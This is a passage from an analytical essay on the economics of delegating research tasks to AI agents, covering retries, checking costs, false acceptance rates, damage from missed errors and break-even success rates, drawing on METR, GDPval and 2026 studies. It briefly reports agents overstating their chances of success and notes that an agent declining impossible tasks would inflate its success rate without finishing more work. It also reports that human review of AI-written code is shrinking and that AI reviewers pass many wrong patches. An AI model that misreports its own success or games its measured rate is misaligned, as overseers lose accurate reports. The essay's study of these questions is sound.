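If the agent could predict which tasks it would never solve, the employer could give those to a human immediately and have the agent retry the others until it solved them. The impossible tasks would cost $1,500 each, the mixed tasks $390 and the easy ones $195, for an average of $695. This is $223 less than under the best policy without such predictions. About $130 of the saving comes from not attempting impossible tasks, and the rest from retrying mixed tasks until they are solved.

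The frontier cost-of-pass, with checking added, would also be $695 here, because it is based on the cheaper of model and human for each problem once the success rates are known. An employer with a new task doesn't know its success rate, and so should expect to pay more than the frontier cost.

Current evidence suggests that agents can provide only part of this knowledge. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident about its success, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The models' choices about which tasks to accept were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so their bad decisions came from those estimates.

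Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three coding agents to predict their success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger software changes. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions made before starting work scored 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Because there were only 100 tasks, the margins of error for the two best scores extend down to about 0.5.

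A team can correct a model's overconfidence if it keeps records. GPT-5.2-Codex, reviewing finished work, estimated a 73% chance of success on average when the true rate was 35%. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled those estimates to match the results, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it doesn't help an employer choose between tasks. Asking several models didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before starting about whether a task would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

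A signal with an AUROC of 0.64 would save little in the running example. One such signal would be a warning that comes before half of the failures and 22% of the successes. Attempts with a warning would still succeed 31% of the time, well above the required 13%, so the employer should still make the first attempt. The warning becomes useful after a failure. If it appears on half of the impossible tasks and 22% of the mixed ones, the employer should make only one attempt at tasks with a warning, and up to three at the others, before handing them over. This would save about $16 per task, compared with $223 for perfect foresight.

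Drops in the model's confidence during a run were no more useful. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude's confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of cases, and it fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Stopping runs when confidence dropped would have ended many that would have succeeded.

Training may improve these predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. Training raised its AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 on recorded runs in two text-based game environments and a simulated web shop. In the two game environments, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success at least as well as the trained model, so part of the improvement has a simple explanation.

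In live runs, where Hathidara could compare several attempts at the same task, the trained agent recognized from its first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An employer deciding whether to have an agent try a task at all needs the first ability. However, the environments are much simpler than research, and nobody has shown that a frontier agent can learn to recognize which ten-hour tasks it would fail.

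When Barkan and colleagues gave models experience of earlier failures, some became less overconfident and made significantly better choices about which tasks to accept, while others did not. An employer who lets an agent decline tasks should also count the tasks it declines. In the running example, an agent that declined every impossible task would raise its success rate per attempt from 50% to 75% without finishing any more tasks.

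## What checking costs and what missed errors cost

In the running example, a researcher spends an hour, worth $150, checking each attempt at a ten-hour task. The employer pays for this hour whether the attempt succeeded or failed, because only the check shows which it was. If attempts are independent, a finished task takes 1/p attempts on average, so checking costs v/p per completed task. For the ten-hour task this is $300, or two hours of the researcher's time, compared with $90 for tokens.

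Checking costs more than three times as much as tokens. This holds at every success rate because both costs grow with the number of attempts. Free tokens would cut the cost of a finished task from $390 to $300, while halving the checking time would cut it to $240. Longer tasks need more attempts, and each check also takes longer. On the logistic curve, a 40-hour task needs 4.3 attempts and each check takes four hours, so the researcher spends 17 hours checking to avoid 40 hours of work.

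The revised forum model gives similar results once it includes checking. It assumes that a review takes 20% as long as the task, so for each hour the task would take a human, checking costs $30 and computing costs $17.60. For an agent with a five-hour horizon, checking raises the cost of an eight-hour task from 0.31 to 0.83 times the human cost, and that of a 40-hour task from 2.3 to 6.2 times. In the comment that prompted the revision, Ord suggested that if the hazard rate falls during a task, the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of the AI, may be what makes long tasks too expensive.

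The forum analyst estimated that checking makes up 45% to 70% of the total cost across plausible assumptions. The upper figure looks too low, because the model's own formula gives 79% if a step costs $0.10 instead of $0.22, and the share in the running example is 77%.

### The shortest horizon at which checking pays

If tokens are free, an agent that retries until it succeeds costs v/p in checking per finished task. This is less than the human cost H only if p is greater than v/H, the checking share. The same condition applies if the agent gets one attempt and a human takes over after a failure, so it does not require attempts to be independent.

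The next table gives the minimum 50% horizon that meets this condition for a 40-hour task under each success curve. The Weibull column contains the forum analyst's results, and the other two come from applying the same condition to the curves from earlier sections.

| Checking share | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Logistic, b = 0.87 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 12.0 hours |
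| 20% | 12.0 hours | 8.1 hours | 17.2 hours |
| 30% | 18.2 hours | 15.1 hours | 23.0 hours |

The minimum horizon grows in proportion to task length, so an 80-hour task needs twice the horizon of a 40-hour task. With a ten-hour horizon, the agent in the running example meets the condition for a 40-hour task on the logistic and Weibull curves if checking takes 10% as long as the task. If checking takes 20% as long, it meets the condition only on the logistic curve.

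These minimums assume that checking takes a fixed share of the task's length. Some results are much easier to check than to produce, such as a repaired program that either runs or crashes. Checking others takes expensive computing as well as human attention, as it did when METR repeatedly tested its agents' NanoGPT solutions.

### GDPval's review-and-rework method

The 10% checking share in the running example is an assumption. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, provides a measured figure, though for office work rather than research. Its 1,320 tasks come from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. On the 220 tasks analyzed for cost, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, worth $361 at median wages. Other professionals took an average of 109 minutes, as recorded by software, to assess a result,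 worth $86. The checking share was therefore 24% of the cost of having a professional do the task.

Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated what a task would cost if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result and redid the work if it was not good enough. Write M for the cost of running the model, R for the review, H for the human's work and w for the model's win rate, the probability that a grader prefers its result to a professional's. The expected cost is

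M + R + (1 − w) · H

If the expert tries up to n times before taking over, it is

(M + R) · [1 − (1 − w)^n] / w + (1 − w)^n · H

The table uses the fallback formulas from the previous section and assumes independent attempts. It shows how many times cheaper each approach would be than an unaided professional. A figure below one means that using the model costs more.

| Model | Win rate | Model cost alone | One try, then human | Retries until a win |
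|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A ratio of 474 means that running GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task. Review cost over a hundred times as much, so cheaper tokens would have made no noticeable difference. The time savings also shrank. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional before review and rework, but including them, it was only 1.12 times as fast with one try and 1.39 times as fast with retries.

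The win rate is a demanding standard, because an employer can often use a result that is slightly worse than a professional's. Other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing results most often called them "acceptable but subpar", and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If the employer had redone only that 29%, one try would have cost $151, and GPT-5 would have been 2.4 times cheaper than the professional instead of 1.18 times.

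The 109 minutes may also be too long for an employer who already knows the task, since graders had to read the instructions and compare at least two results. Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get faster and win rates to rise as an expert learns to correct the model. But their last column assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Their human alternative also leaves out any review of the professional's work and the chance that it is unusable.

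At GDPval's ratio of checking cost to human cost, a check in the running example would cost about $360 instead of $150. One attempt with a human fallback would cost $1,155, or 77% of the human cost, up from 63%. A second attempt would no longer be worthwhile, because it would cost 27% as much as the human but succeed only 17% of the time.

### How much reviewing people do in 2026

Models newer than GPT-5 succeed more often, which reduces the number of reviews per finished task but doesn't shorten each review. Studies from 2026 show how companies have responded to having more AI work to check, though they measure workload and delays rather than the minutes a reviewer spends.

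The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), tracked 802 developers until April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

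So the company checked each change less thoroughly and left more of the work to AI, instead of paying for twice as much checking. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality did not fall sharply. But developers only reverse errors they notice, and with fewer people reading the code, they may miss more.

Public AI research code shows a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied 2,135 repositories and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50%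 in early 2024 to below 30%. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at popular repositories more generally and found that, of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, 59% had been reviewed only by other agents. Maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment.

The evidence on time per review is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. In teams that used AI heavily, review time per pull request rose by 91%, but the average pull request grew by 154%, so reviewers may have spent less time on each line. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull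 requests drew more comments but merged sooner, though both differences were negligible. AI-written code does not seem much slower to review than human code of the same length, and reviewers are busier mainly because there is more code to review.

None of these studies gives the cost of checking research as a share of the human cost of doing it. A tenth is plausible for a reviewer who knows the project and has good tests, and GDPval's figure of a quarter is a safer assumption for unfamiliar work. Even a long review may omit important steps. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* journals. Several said that AI reviewers had read the authors' code and found problems there that human reviewers would not have looked for. One said that reading code regularly would take too much time.

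### When the check makes mistakes

Until now, the check in the running example has caught every failure. Suppose instead that a failed attempt passes 10% of the time, so that the false acceptance rate f is 0.1. Out of 100 attempts at a ten-hour task, 50 succeed and 50 fail. If the reviewer accepts all the good results, the accepted pile contains 50 good results and five bad ones, so 91% of it is correct. In general, the correct share of accepted results is

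p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

On a harder task with p = 0.2, the reviewer accepts all 20 good results and 8 of the 80 failures, so only 71% of the accepted results are correct. The reviewer still misses one failure in ten, but there are more failures and fewer good results. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds, as may happen when an agent tests speculative research ideas, 34% of the accepted results are correct.

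*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-driven discovery, applies the same arithmetic to a growing body of knowledge. As the easy discoveries run out, fewer of an AI system's candidates are both valid and new. If the false acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can then enter the body of knowledge faster than valid new ones. A research team that moves on to harder questions therefore needs a stricter check to keep its accepted results as reliable as before.

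Reviewers also reject good work. If g is the probability that they reject a correct result, the correct share of accepted results becomes

p · (1 − g) / (p · (1 − g) + (1 − p) · f)

With f and g both at 0.1, the share falls slightly, from 91% to 90% at p = 0.5 and from 71% to 69% at p = 0.2. False rejections mainly cost money. In the running example, they raise the cost per correct result from $390 to $433 for someone who retries until a correct result passes. With one attempt and a human fallback, false rejections add $75, because a human redoes one good result in every 20 attempts.

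A careless check can make AI look cheaper. With f = 0.1 and no false rejections, the reviewer accepts 55% of attempts, so an employer who counts every accepted result as finished calculates a cost of $355 per task, compared with $390 with a perfect check. The $35 difference comes entirely from counting errors as completed work.

### Why retries let more errors through

If every attempt has the same chance of success, retrying does not change the share of accepted results that are correct, which is 91% in the running example. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that an employer who keeps trying until a result passes ends up with exactly this share, however large the budget.

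Retries lead reviewers to accept more wrong results when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose again that the agent's success rate per attempt is 100% on a third of tasks, 50% on another third and zero on the rest. The first attempt finishes all the easy tasks, so later attempts go mostly to tasks the agent cannot do. Each attempt at one of those tasks produces another wrong result that the reviewer might accept.

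| Attempt | Wrong share of results accepted at this attempt | Wrong share of all results accepted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 33% | 13% |
| 3 | 47% | 16% |
| 4 | 63% | 19% |
| No limit | – | 36% |

With no limit on attempts, the reviewer eventually accepts an output for every task, including those the agent can never solve. The completion rate would then be 100%, even though some of the accepted outputs are wrong.

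Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on mathematics problems by asking human experts to judge answers that an automatic check had accepted. The experts found 28% wrong when a problem had needed two attempts to produce an accepted answer, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. This increase is less steep than the one in the table. Two language models that judged the same answers found far fewer errors. The better one found 24% wrong in the five-to-eight group, so a team that used such a model to estimate its false acceptance rate would have greatly underestimated it.

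Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in short programming exercises. They accepted the first solution that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. Models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, and the errors accumulated on the hard ones. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the ordinary tests. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives, including on a set of programming contest problems that Stroebl and colleagues had not used.

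Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if an accepted error does harm. They gave a correct solution a value of one, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one and treated computing as free. With a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they show. With a high enough penalty, a weak model did best by making no attempts. The models are old and the exercises far simpler than research, but the reason for the result, shown in the table above, applies wherever tasks differ in difficulty and the check is imperfect.

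### What an accepted error costs

When a team accepts a wrong result, it eventually has to redo the task, and it may have done other damage in the meantime. Damage, D, is everything beyond the cost of redoing the task. With one attempt, a human fallback and no false rejections, the expected cost is

a + v + (1 − p) · H + (1 − p) · f · D

The first three terms are the same as with a perfect check, because a human does the task after every failure, whether someone discovers it now or later. In the running example with f = 0.1, one attempt in 20 ends in an accepted error, so the expected cost is $945 plus 5% of D.

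In research, most of D comes from what people do with the result. Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a new way of filtering training data improves a model. If a colleague spends 20 hours and two $500 experiments building on the finding before anyone notices the mistake, D is $4,000. If the team instead uses the finding to plan a $1 million training run, and the error has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the run, D is $100,000.

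| What follows an accepted error | Damage | Expected cost, f = 10% | Expected cost, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices before using the result | $0 | $945 | $945 |
| A colleague builds on it for 20 hours | $4,000 | $1,145 | $965 |
| The team uses it to plan a training run | $100,000 | $5,945 | $1,445 |

Whether using the AI for the same ten-hour task saves money therefore depends on how the team will use the answer. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the saving over paying a human $1,500 disappears when D reaches $11,100. A fair comparison would also include D for unnoticed human errors. If researchers made such errors on 2% of these tasks, the expected cost of having one do the task that informs the training run would be $3,500, not $1,500.

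Damage is hard to estimate because a few errors may cause most of it. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of their calculations. If 3% of the accepted errors in the running example cost $100,000 each and the rest did no damage, D would average $3,000 and add $150 to the expected cost of each task. A team could complete dozens of tasks without seeing an expensive error and conclude that D was zero. This is one reason why, as METR points out in its note on measuring agents, eliminating the last 5% of failures can be worth far more than an equal gain for an agent that still fails more than half the time.

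Damage also reduces the number of attempts worth making. With a perfect check, the employer in the running example did best with two attempts when tasks divided into thirds. With f = 0.1, the second attempt still saves about $25 per task before damage, but it raises the chance of an accepted error from 5% to 8.75%. The employer should stop after one attempt if D is more than $660, which is less than half the cost of the task.

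### Automatic, AI and human checks

Automatic checks cost almost nothing per run, but their error rates vary widely. A proof checker is a program that rejects any formal proof with an invalid logical step, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that software tests are less comprehensive and can pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones.

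In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 18.6% of 14,446 passing SWE-bench Verified patches from 39 agents failed a stronger set of tests. This is the share of accepted results that are wrong. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong results that are accepted, also depends on how many attempts fail. If half of all attempts pass, as in the running example, the rate is about 16%, or 33% by the stricter standard of METR's maintainers, who would have rejected about half of the passing patches.

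Shen and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer could catch errors that the usual tests had missed. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, and each model ran at three effort levels. The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst, Haiku 5.5 at low effort, accepted 78%.

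| Check | Cost per check | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tests | almost nothing | 16% to 33%, if half of attempts pass | not measured |
| Haiku 5.5, high effort, after the tests | $0.008 | 51% | 11% |
| Opus 5.5, medium effort, after the tests | $0.09 | 47% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5, high effort, after the tests | $0.12 | 45% | 6% |
| Human expert on GDPval | $86 | not measured | not measured |

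An AI reviewer that costs twelve cents is useful even if it misses 45% of errors. If the tests let through 16% of failures and the reviewer accepts 45% of those, the two together let through about 7%. Shen and colleagues calculate that 83% of the Django patches that pass the tests are correct, compared with 91% of those that Opus also accepts at high effort. If half of the incoming patches are wrong, only 67% of those the reviewer accepts are correct.

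The 45% may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stronger test checked, so some of the accepted patches may have been fine. Django is also unusually familiar to these models. Given only a problem's description, Opus reproduced two thirds of the changed lines in the official repair that were not already in the description. It accepted wrong patches more often in reviews where it relied on such memories. On a new research project, Opus would not have these memories or make the errors that came with them, so its rates could be quite different.

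Running the same reviewer twice is unlikely to help much. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews, no verdict changed. A different model may be a better second reviewer. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that strong ones were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a related model. Checking worked best when the models came from unrelated families. The models they tested were small by current standards, but an employer can apply the finding at no extra cost by choosing a reviewer and an agent from different developers.

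The 10% used above for f is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how often human reviewers accept faulty AI research. Human reviewers often disagree with each other. On GDPval, two experts agreed about which result was better 71% of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Strict reviewers may also reject close to a third of usable work, as METR's maintainers did with human patches that their projects had already merged.

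The choice between an AI and a human check depends mostly on D, the cost of a missed error. Suppose an AI review of the ten-hour task costs $5 and misses 45% of errors, while the researcher's $150 check misses 10%. Ignoring false rejections, the expected cost is $800 plus 22.5% of D with the AI check and $945 plus 5% of D with the human check. The AI check is cheaper if D is below about $830. It would suit a quick exploratory analysis that someone will repeat anyway, but not a result that colleagues will build on for days.

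An employer can also use both, with the researcher checking only what the AI accepts. The researcher would check 70% of attempts instead of all of them, which would save $46, but redoing the 6% of good results that the AI wrongly rejects would cost $45 on average. The main benefit is that fewer errors get through. If the researcher still misses one in ten of the errors that reach them, accepted errors fall from 5% of attempts to about 2%, which saves $110 per task when D is $4,000. The errors that an AI reviewer misses may also be harder for people to spot, which would reduce this benefit.

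The employer could recover some of the wrongly rejected work by having the researcher read the AI's objections before discarding a result. In Shen and colleagues' study, most rejections of wrong patches cited the actual defect, while most false alarms were about behavior that the official repair shared. A researcher who knows the project could often tell the two apart in well under an hour.

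## Which success rate makes delegation worthwhile

Handing a task to an AI agent can save money even if the agent usually fails. In the running example, it costs $195 to have the agent attempt a ten-hour task and to check the result, and each success saves $1,500 of human work. An employer who gets one success in seven attempts spends $1,365 to save $1,500. With one success in eight attempts, the employer spends $1,560, so using a human is cheaper.

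### The break-even rate with a perfect check

If the agent gets one attempt and a human takes over after a failure, the expected cost is a + v + (1 − p) · H. This is less than H when

p > (a + v) / H

If attempts are independent, an employer who retries until one succeeds pays (a + v)/p on average, which is less than H under the same condition. The break-even success rate in the running example is therefore 13% under either policy, though allowing more attempts changes the size of the saving.

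With one attempt, the saving is (p − 0.13) · H. On the logistic curve, this is $555 for a ten-hour task and peaks at about $680 for a 25-hour task, although the agent succeeds at only 31% of tasks that long. For an 80-hour task, the saving is $130, about 1% of the human cost. The peak saving equals the cost of four and a half hours of the researcher's time, so a researcher who would need longer than that to explain a task to the agent loses money by delegating it, whatever its length.

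### The longest task worth delegating

The success curves turn a break-even rate into a task length. For the logistic, Barry's note for METR gives the length at which an agent succeeds with probability p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For the Weibull, the corresponding length is h · (log₂(1/p))^(1/k), and k = 1 gives the constant hazard. At a minimum success rate of 13%, the longest worthwhile task is about 9 times the 50% horizon on the logistic curve, 6 times on the Weibull and 3 times with a constant hazard. The table gives these lengths for a ten-hour horizon at several cost levels. Its last row assumes that every ten hours of work requires a $500 experiment, whether the AI or the human does the work.

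| Costs | Break-even rate | Logistic, b = 0.87 | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 3%, free automatic check | 3% | 544 hours | 149 hours | 51 hours |
| Attempt 3%, check 10% (running example) | 13% | 89 hours | 60 hours | 29 hours |
| Attempt 3%, check 24% (as on GDPval) | 27% | 31 hours | 29 hours | 19 hours |
| Running example with experiments | 35% | 21 hours | 20 hours | 15 hours |

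When attempts and checks are cheap, the answer depends heavily on which of the three curves is used, and most of the task lengths are beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. When attempts and checks are expensive, the three curves give nearly the same answer. An employer with costly checks can therefore be more confident about which tasks to delegate than an employer with free checks.

A stricter standard of acceptance also lowers the maximum length of a task worth delegating. If only half of the results that pass a scoring program are usable, the agent has to pass at least 26% of the time for delegation to be worthwhile. On the logistic curve, this limits tasks to 33 hours. If the stricter standard instead reduces the horizon to 2.8 hours, the limit is 25 hours.

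All these lengths are proportional to h, so they are as uncertain as h is. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the running example's 89 hours anywhere between 39 and 204. A few tasks can also have a large effect. When Barry removed the publicly available tasks from METR's suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by less than 10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. At the average slope, leaving out the public tasks cuts the longest worthwhile task for Opus 4.6 from 107 hours to 64.

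An employer who used the slope fitted to Opus 4.6 alone, instead of the average, would get a limit of about 290 hours. That slope is shallow partly because the model failed some trivial tasks. In Barry's altered data, where Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve is steeper and the limit drops to about 70 hours. Better performance on short tasks should not make long tasks less worth delegating, so the 290-hour limit comes mostly from the fitting method.

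### Why retries need a higher success rate

The 13% applies to retries only if attempts are independent, which the evidence contradicts. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task, the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds is p · (1 − p) · (1 − ρ). Dividing by the chance of the first failure gives the second attempt's chance of success:

p · (1 − ρ)

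If tasks divide into thirds, as they did in METR's repeated runs of GPT-5, ρ is two thirds, and a second attempt at a ten-hour task in the running example succeeds 17% of the time. A second attempt is then worth its cost only if the task's average success rate is above 0.13 / (1/3), or 39%, which the logistic curve reaches at 17 hours. A first attempt is therefore worthwhile on tasks of up to 89 hours, but a second only on tasks of up to 17 hours.

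This limit depends on ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same task. Barry set ρ at 0.1 in one variant of METR's model, and at that value a second attempt would be worthwhile for tasks of up to 77 hours. GPT-5's results point to a much stronger correlation, though some of this reflects differences in task length, since METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon ranged from 90 minutes to three hours.

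An employer who retries without limit can lose money even if the agent's average success rate is far above 13%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half has an average success rate of 47.5%, but it needs 10.6 attempts per task on average, which cost 137% of what a human would charge.

### The break-even rate when errors get through

When the check misses some errors, one attempt with a human fallback costs a + v + (1 − p) · (H + f · D). This is less than H when

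p > (a + v + f · D) / (H + f · D)

Solving for f · D shows how costly missed errors have to be before a given success rate becomes the right threshold:

f · D = (p · H − a − v) / (1 − p)

The table applies this to the ten-hour task.

| Break-even rate | f · D as a multiple of H | f · D | Damage if f = 10% | Damage if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | 0.74 | $1,110 | $11,100 | $111,000 |
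| 80% | 3.35 | $5,025 | $50,250 | $502,500 |
| 99% | 86 | $129,000 | $1.29 million | $12.9 million |

An employer who knows the success rate can use the same formula to find how much damage is tolerable. With the success rates that Udinmwen reports for OpenAI's agents, the running example's costs and a false acceptance rate of 10%, delegation is worthwhile as long as a missed error does less damage than a certain multiple of the task's human cost. That multiple is 31 for a training-run check (79% success), 6 for a two- to four-hour research task (46%), and 1.6 for a complex coding task for inference software (25%). A mistake in software that serves every user of a model could easily exceed the limit for coding tasks, so they need a better check before they are worth delegating.

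An error in a ten-minute calculation can harm the planning of a training run as much as an error in a week-long analysis. The next table therefore holds D fixed across task lengths and uses the logistic curve to show which lengths are worth delegating.

| Damage and false acceptance rate | Break-even rate at 10 hours | Lengths worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 13% | up to 89 hours |
| $4,000, f = 10% | 31% | up to 65 hours |
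| $100,000, f = 1% | 48% | about 2 to 23 hours |
| $100,000, f = 10% | 89% | none |

In the third row, a one-hour task is not worth delegating even though the agent succeeds 88% of the time. A success saves at most $150, while one attempt in eight fails, and each failure has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage. Even for tasks of 2 to 23 hours, the saving never exceeds $56. In the last row, the agent isn't worth using for tasks of any length. Its success rate is higher on shorter tasks, but the work it saves shrinks faster than the risk.

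### Counting human errors

These thresholds assume that a human never makes a mistake. Suppose a human makes an unnoticed error with probability e, that it does the same damage D, and that people are just as likely to make one when they redo the agent's failures. The condition becomes

p > (a + v + f · D) / (H + (f + e) · D)

For the $100,000 decision with f = 10%, human errors on 2% of tasks lower the break-even rate from 89% to 76%. The break-even rate cannot exceed f / (f + e), which is 83% here, however large D becomes, because above that rate the agent and its check let through fewer errors than a human would make.

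A break-even rate of 99% is therefore possible only if people make far fewer errors than the check misses. With f = 10%, they would have to make an unnoticed error on fewer than one task in a thousand. That may be true of a routine procedure a specialist has carried out for years, but it is less plausible for a ten-hour research task.

### Whether to use 50%, 80% or 99%

The usual argument for the 50% horizon is that evaluators can measure it best, and Ord gives this as METR's reason for concentrating on it. The choice of curve affects the 50% horizon less than the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon is still uncertain for the strongest models. Cotra, for example, reports a wide interval for Opus 4.6.

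The success rate that makes delegation worthwhile depends on how much missed errors cost, not on which rate is easiest to measure. For a ten-hour task, 50% is the right rate if missed errors cost an average of about $1,110 per failed attempt. If a colleague will notice any error before using the result, 50% is too strict, and an employer who requires it won't delegate the 25-hour tasks on which a single attempt saves the most. The employer can still start from METR's 50% horizon, because it is the best-measured point on the curve, and calculate the task length for a different success rate.

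The 80% horizon appeals to people who want to know what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam uses it for this purpose and finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. A company that waits for 80% success on long tasks may therefore wait longer than METR's chart suggests.

But such a company would often wait unnecessarily. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, yet its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. With the running example's costs and harmless errors, one attempt at a three-hour task would save a third of the human cost. The logistic curve through those two points falls to the break-even rate of 13% at 64 hours, over 300 times the 80% horizon. The 64-hour figure is a long extrapolation, but the data include three-hour tasks, and a company could delegate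 those despite the 12-minute horizon if somebody checks the results.

For a ten-hour task, 80% is the right threshold when missed errors cost about $5,000 per failed attempt. They could cost that much if a team spends weeks building on the result, or if nobody can check it properly.

Ord considers a 99% horizon necessary for much useful work. A checked ten-hour task would need a 99% success rate only if an accepted error did extreme damage, $1.29 million at a false acceptance rate of 10%. The requirement is more realistic for short tasks that nobody checks. With no check, v is zero and f is one, and the break-even rate reaches 99% when an error costs 96 times as much as the human's work. For a three-minute task that a human would do for $7.50, that is $720. An agent that files records, changes settings or sends messages without supervision could plausibly do that much damage with one mistake.

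Nobody yet knows which tasks an agent completes 99% of the time. In the running example, the 99% horizon is three minutes under the logistic model and half a minute under the Weibull, so the three-minute task might or might not qualify. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar growth trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends resemble each other. This helps forecast their growth, but their current level is still unknown.

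A team that can't measure a 99% success rate can improve its check instead. For the ten-hour task with $100,000 at stake, cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% lowers the break-even success rate from 89% to 48%. If the stricter check cost $450 instead of $150, the break-even rate would rise to 60%. METR's data provide some evidence about a 60% success rate, and the team can measure its own false acceptance rate by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers miss.

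### Choosing the length of each piece

An employer who can divide a project into pieces also chooses the success rate. Shorter pieces succeed more often, but a researcher has to specify each one and join the result to the rest. Suppose this takes c hours for every attempt. The attempt and its check cost the equivalent of 0.13t hours of human work, and a finished piece takes 1/p attempts if attempts are independent. On the logistic curve, the cost per hour of human work replaced, as a share of the human cost, is

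(0.13 + c/t) · (1 + (t/10)^0.87)

The first factor falls as pieces get longer, because the fixed cost covers more work. The second rises, because longer pieces need more attempts. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

c / (0.13t + c) = 0.87 · (1 − p)

The left side is the fraction of an attempt's cost that is fixed. If this fraction is larger than 0.87 times the failure rate, the pieces are too short.

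Retries often fail where the first attempt did, so the next table also gives the best length for an employer who allows one attempt per piece and then gives failed pieces to a human. This employer minimizes a cost of 0.13 + c/t + (1 − p).

| Fixed cost per attempt | Best length with retries | Success rate | Cost | Best length with one attempt | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 2.8 hours | 75% | 22% | 1.1 hours | 87% | 35% |
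| 0.5 hours | 7 hours | 58% | 35% | 3 hours | 74% | 56% |
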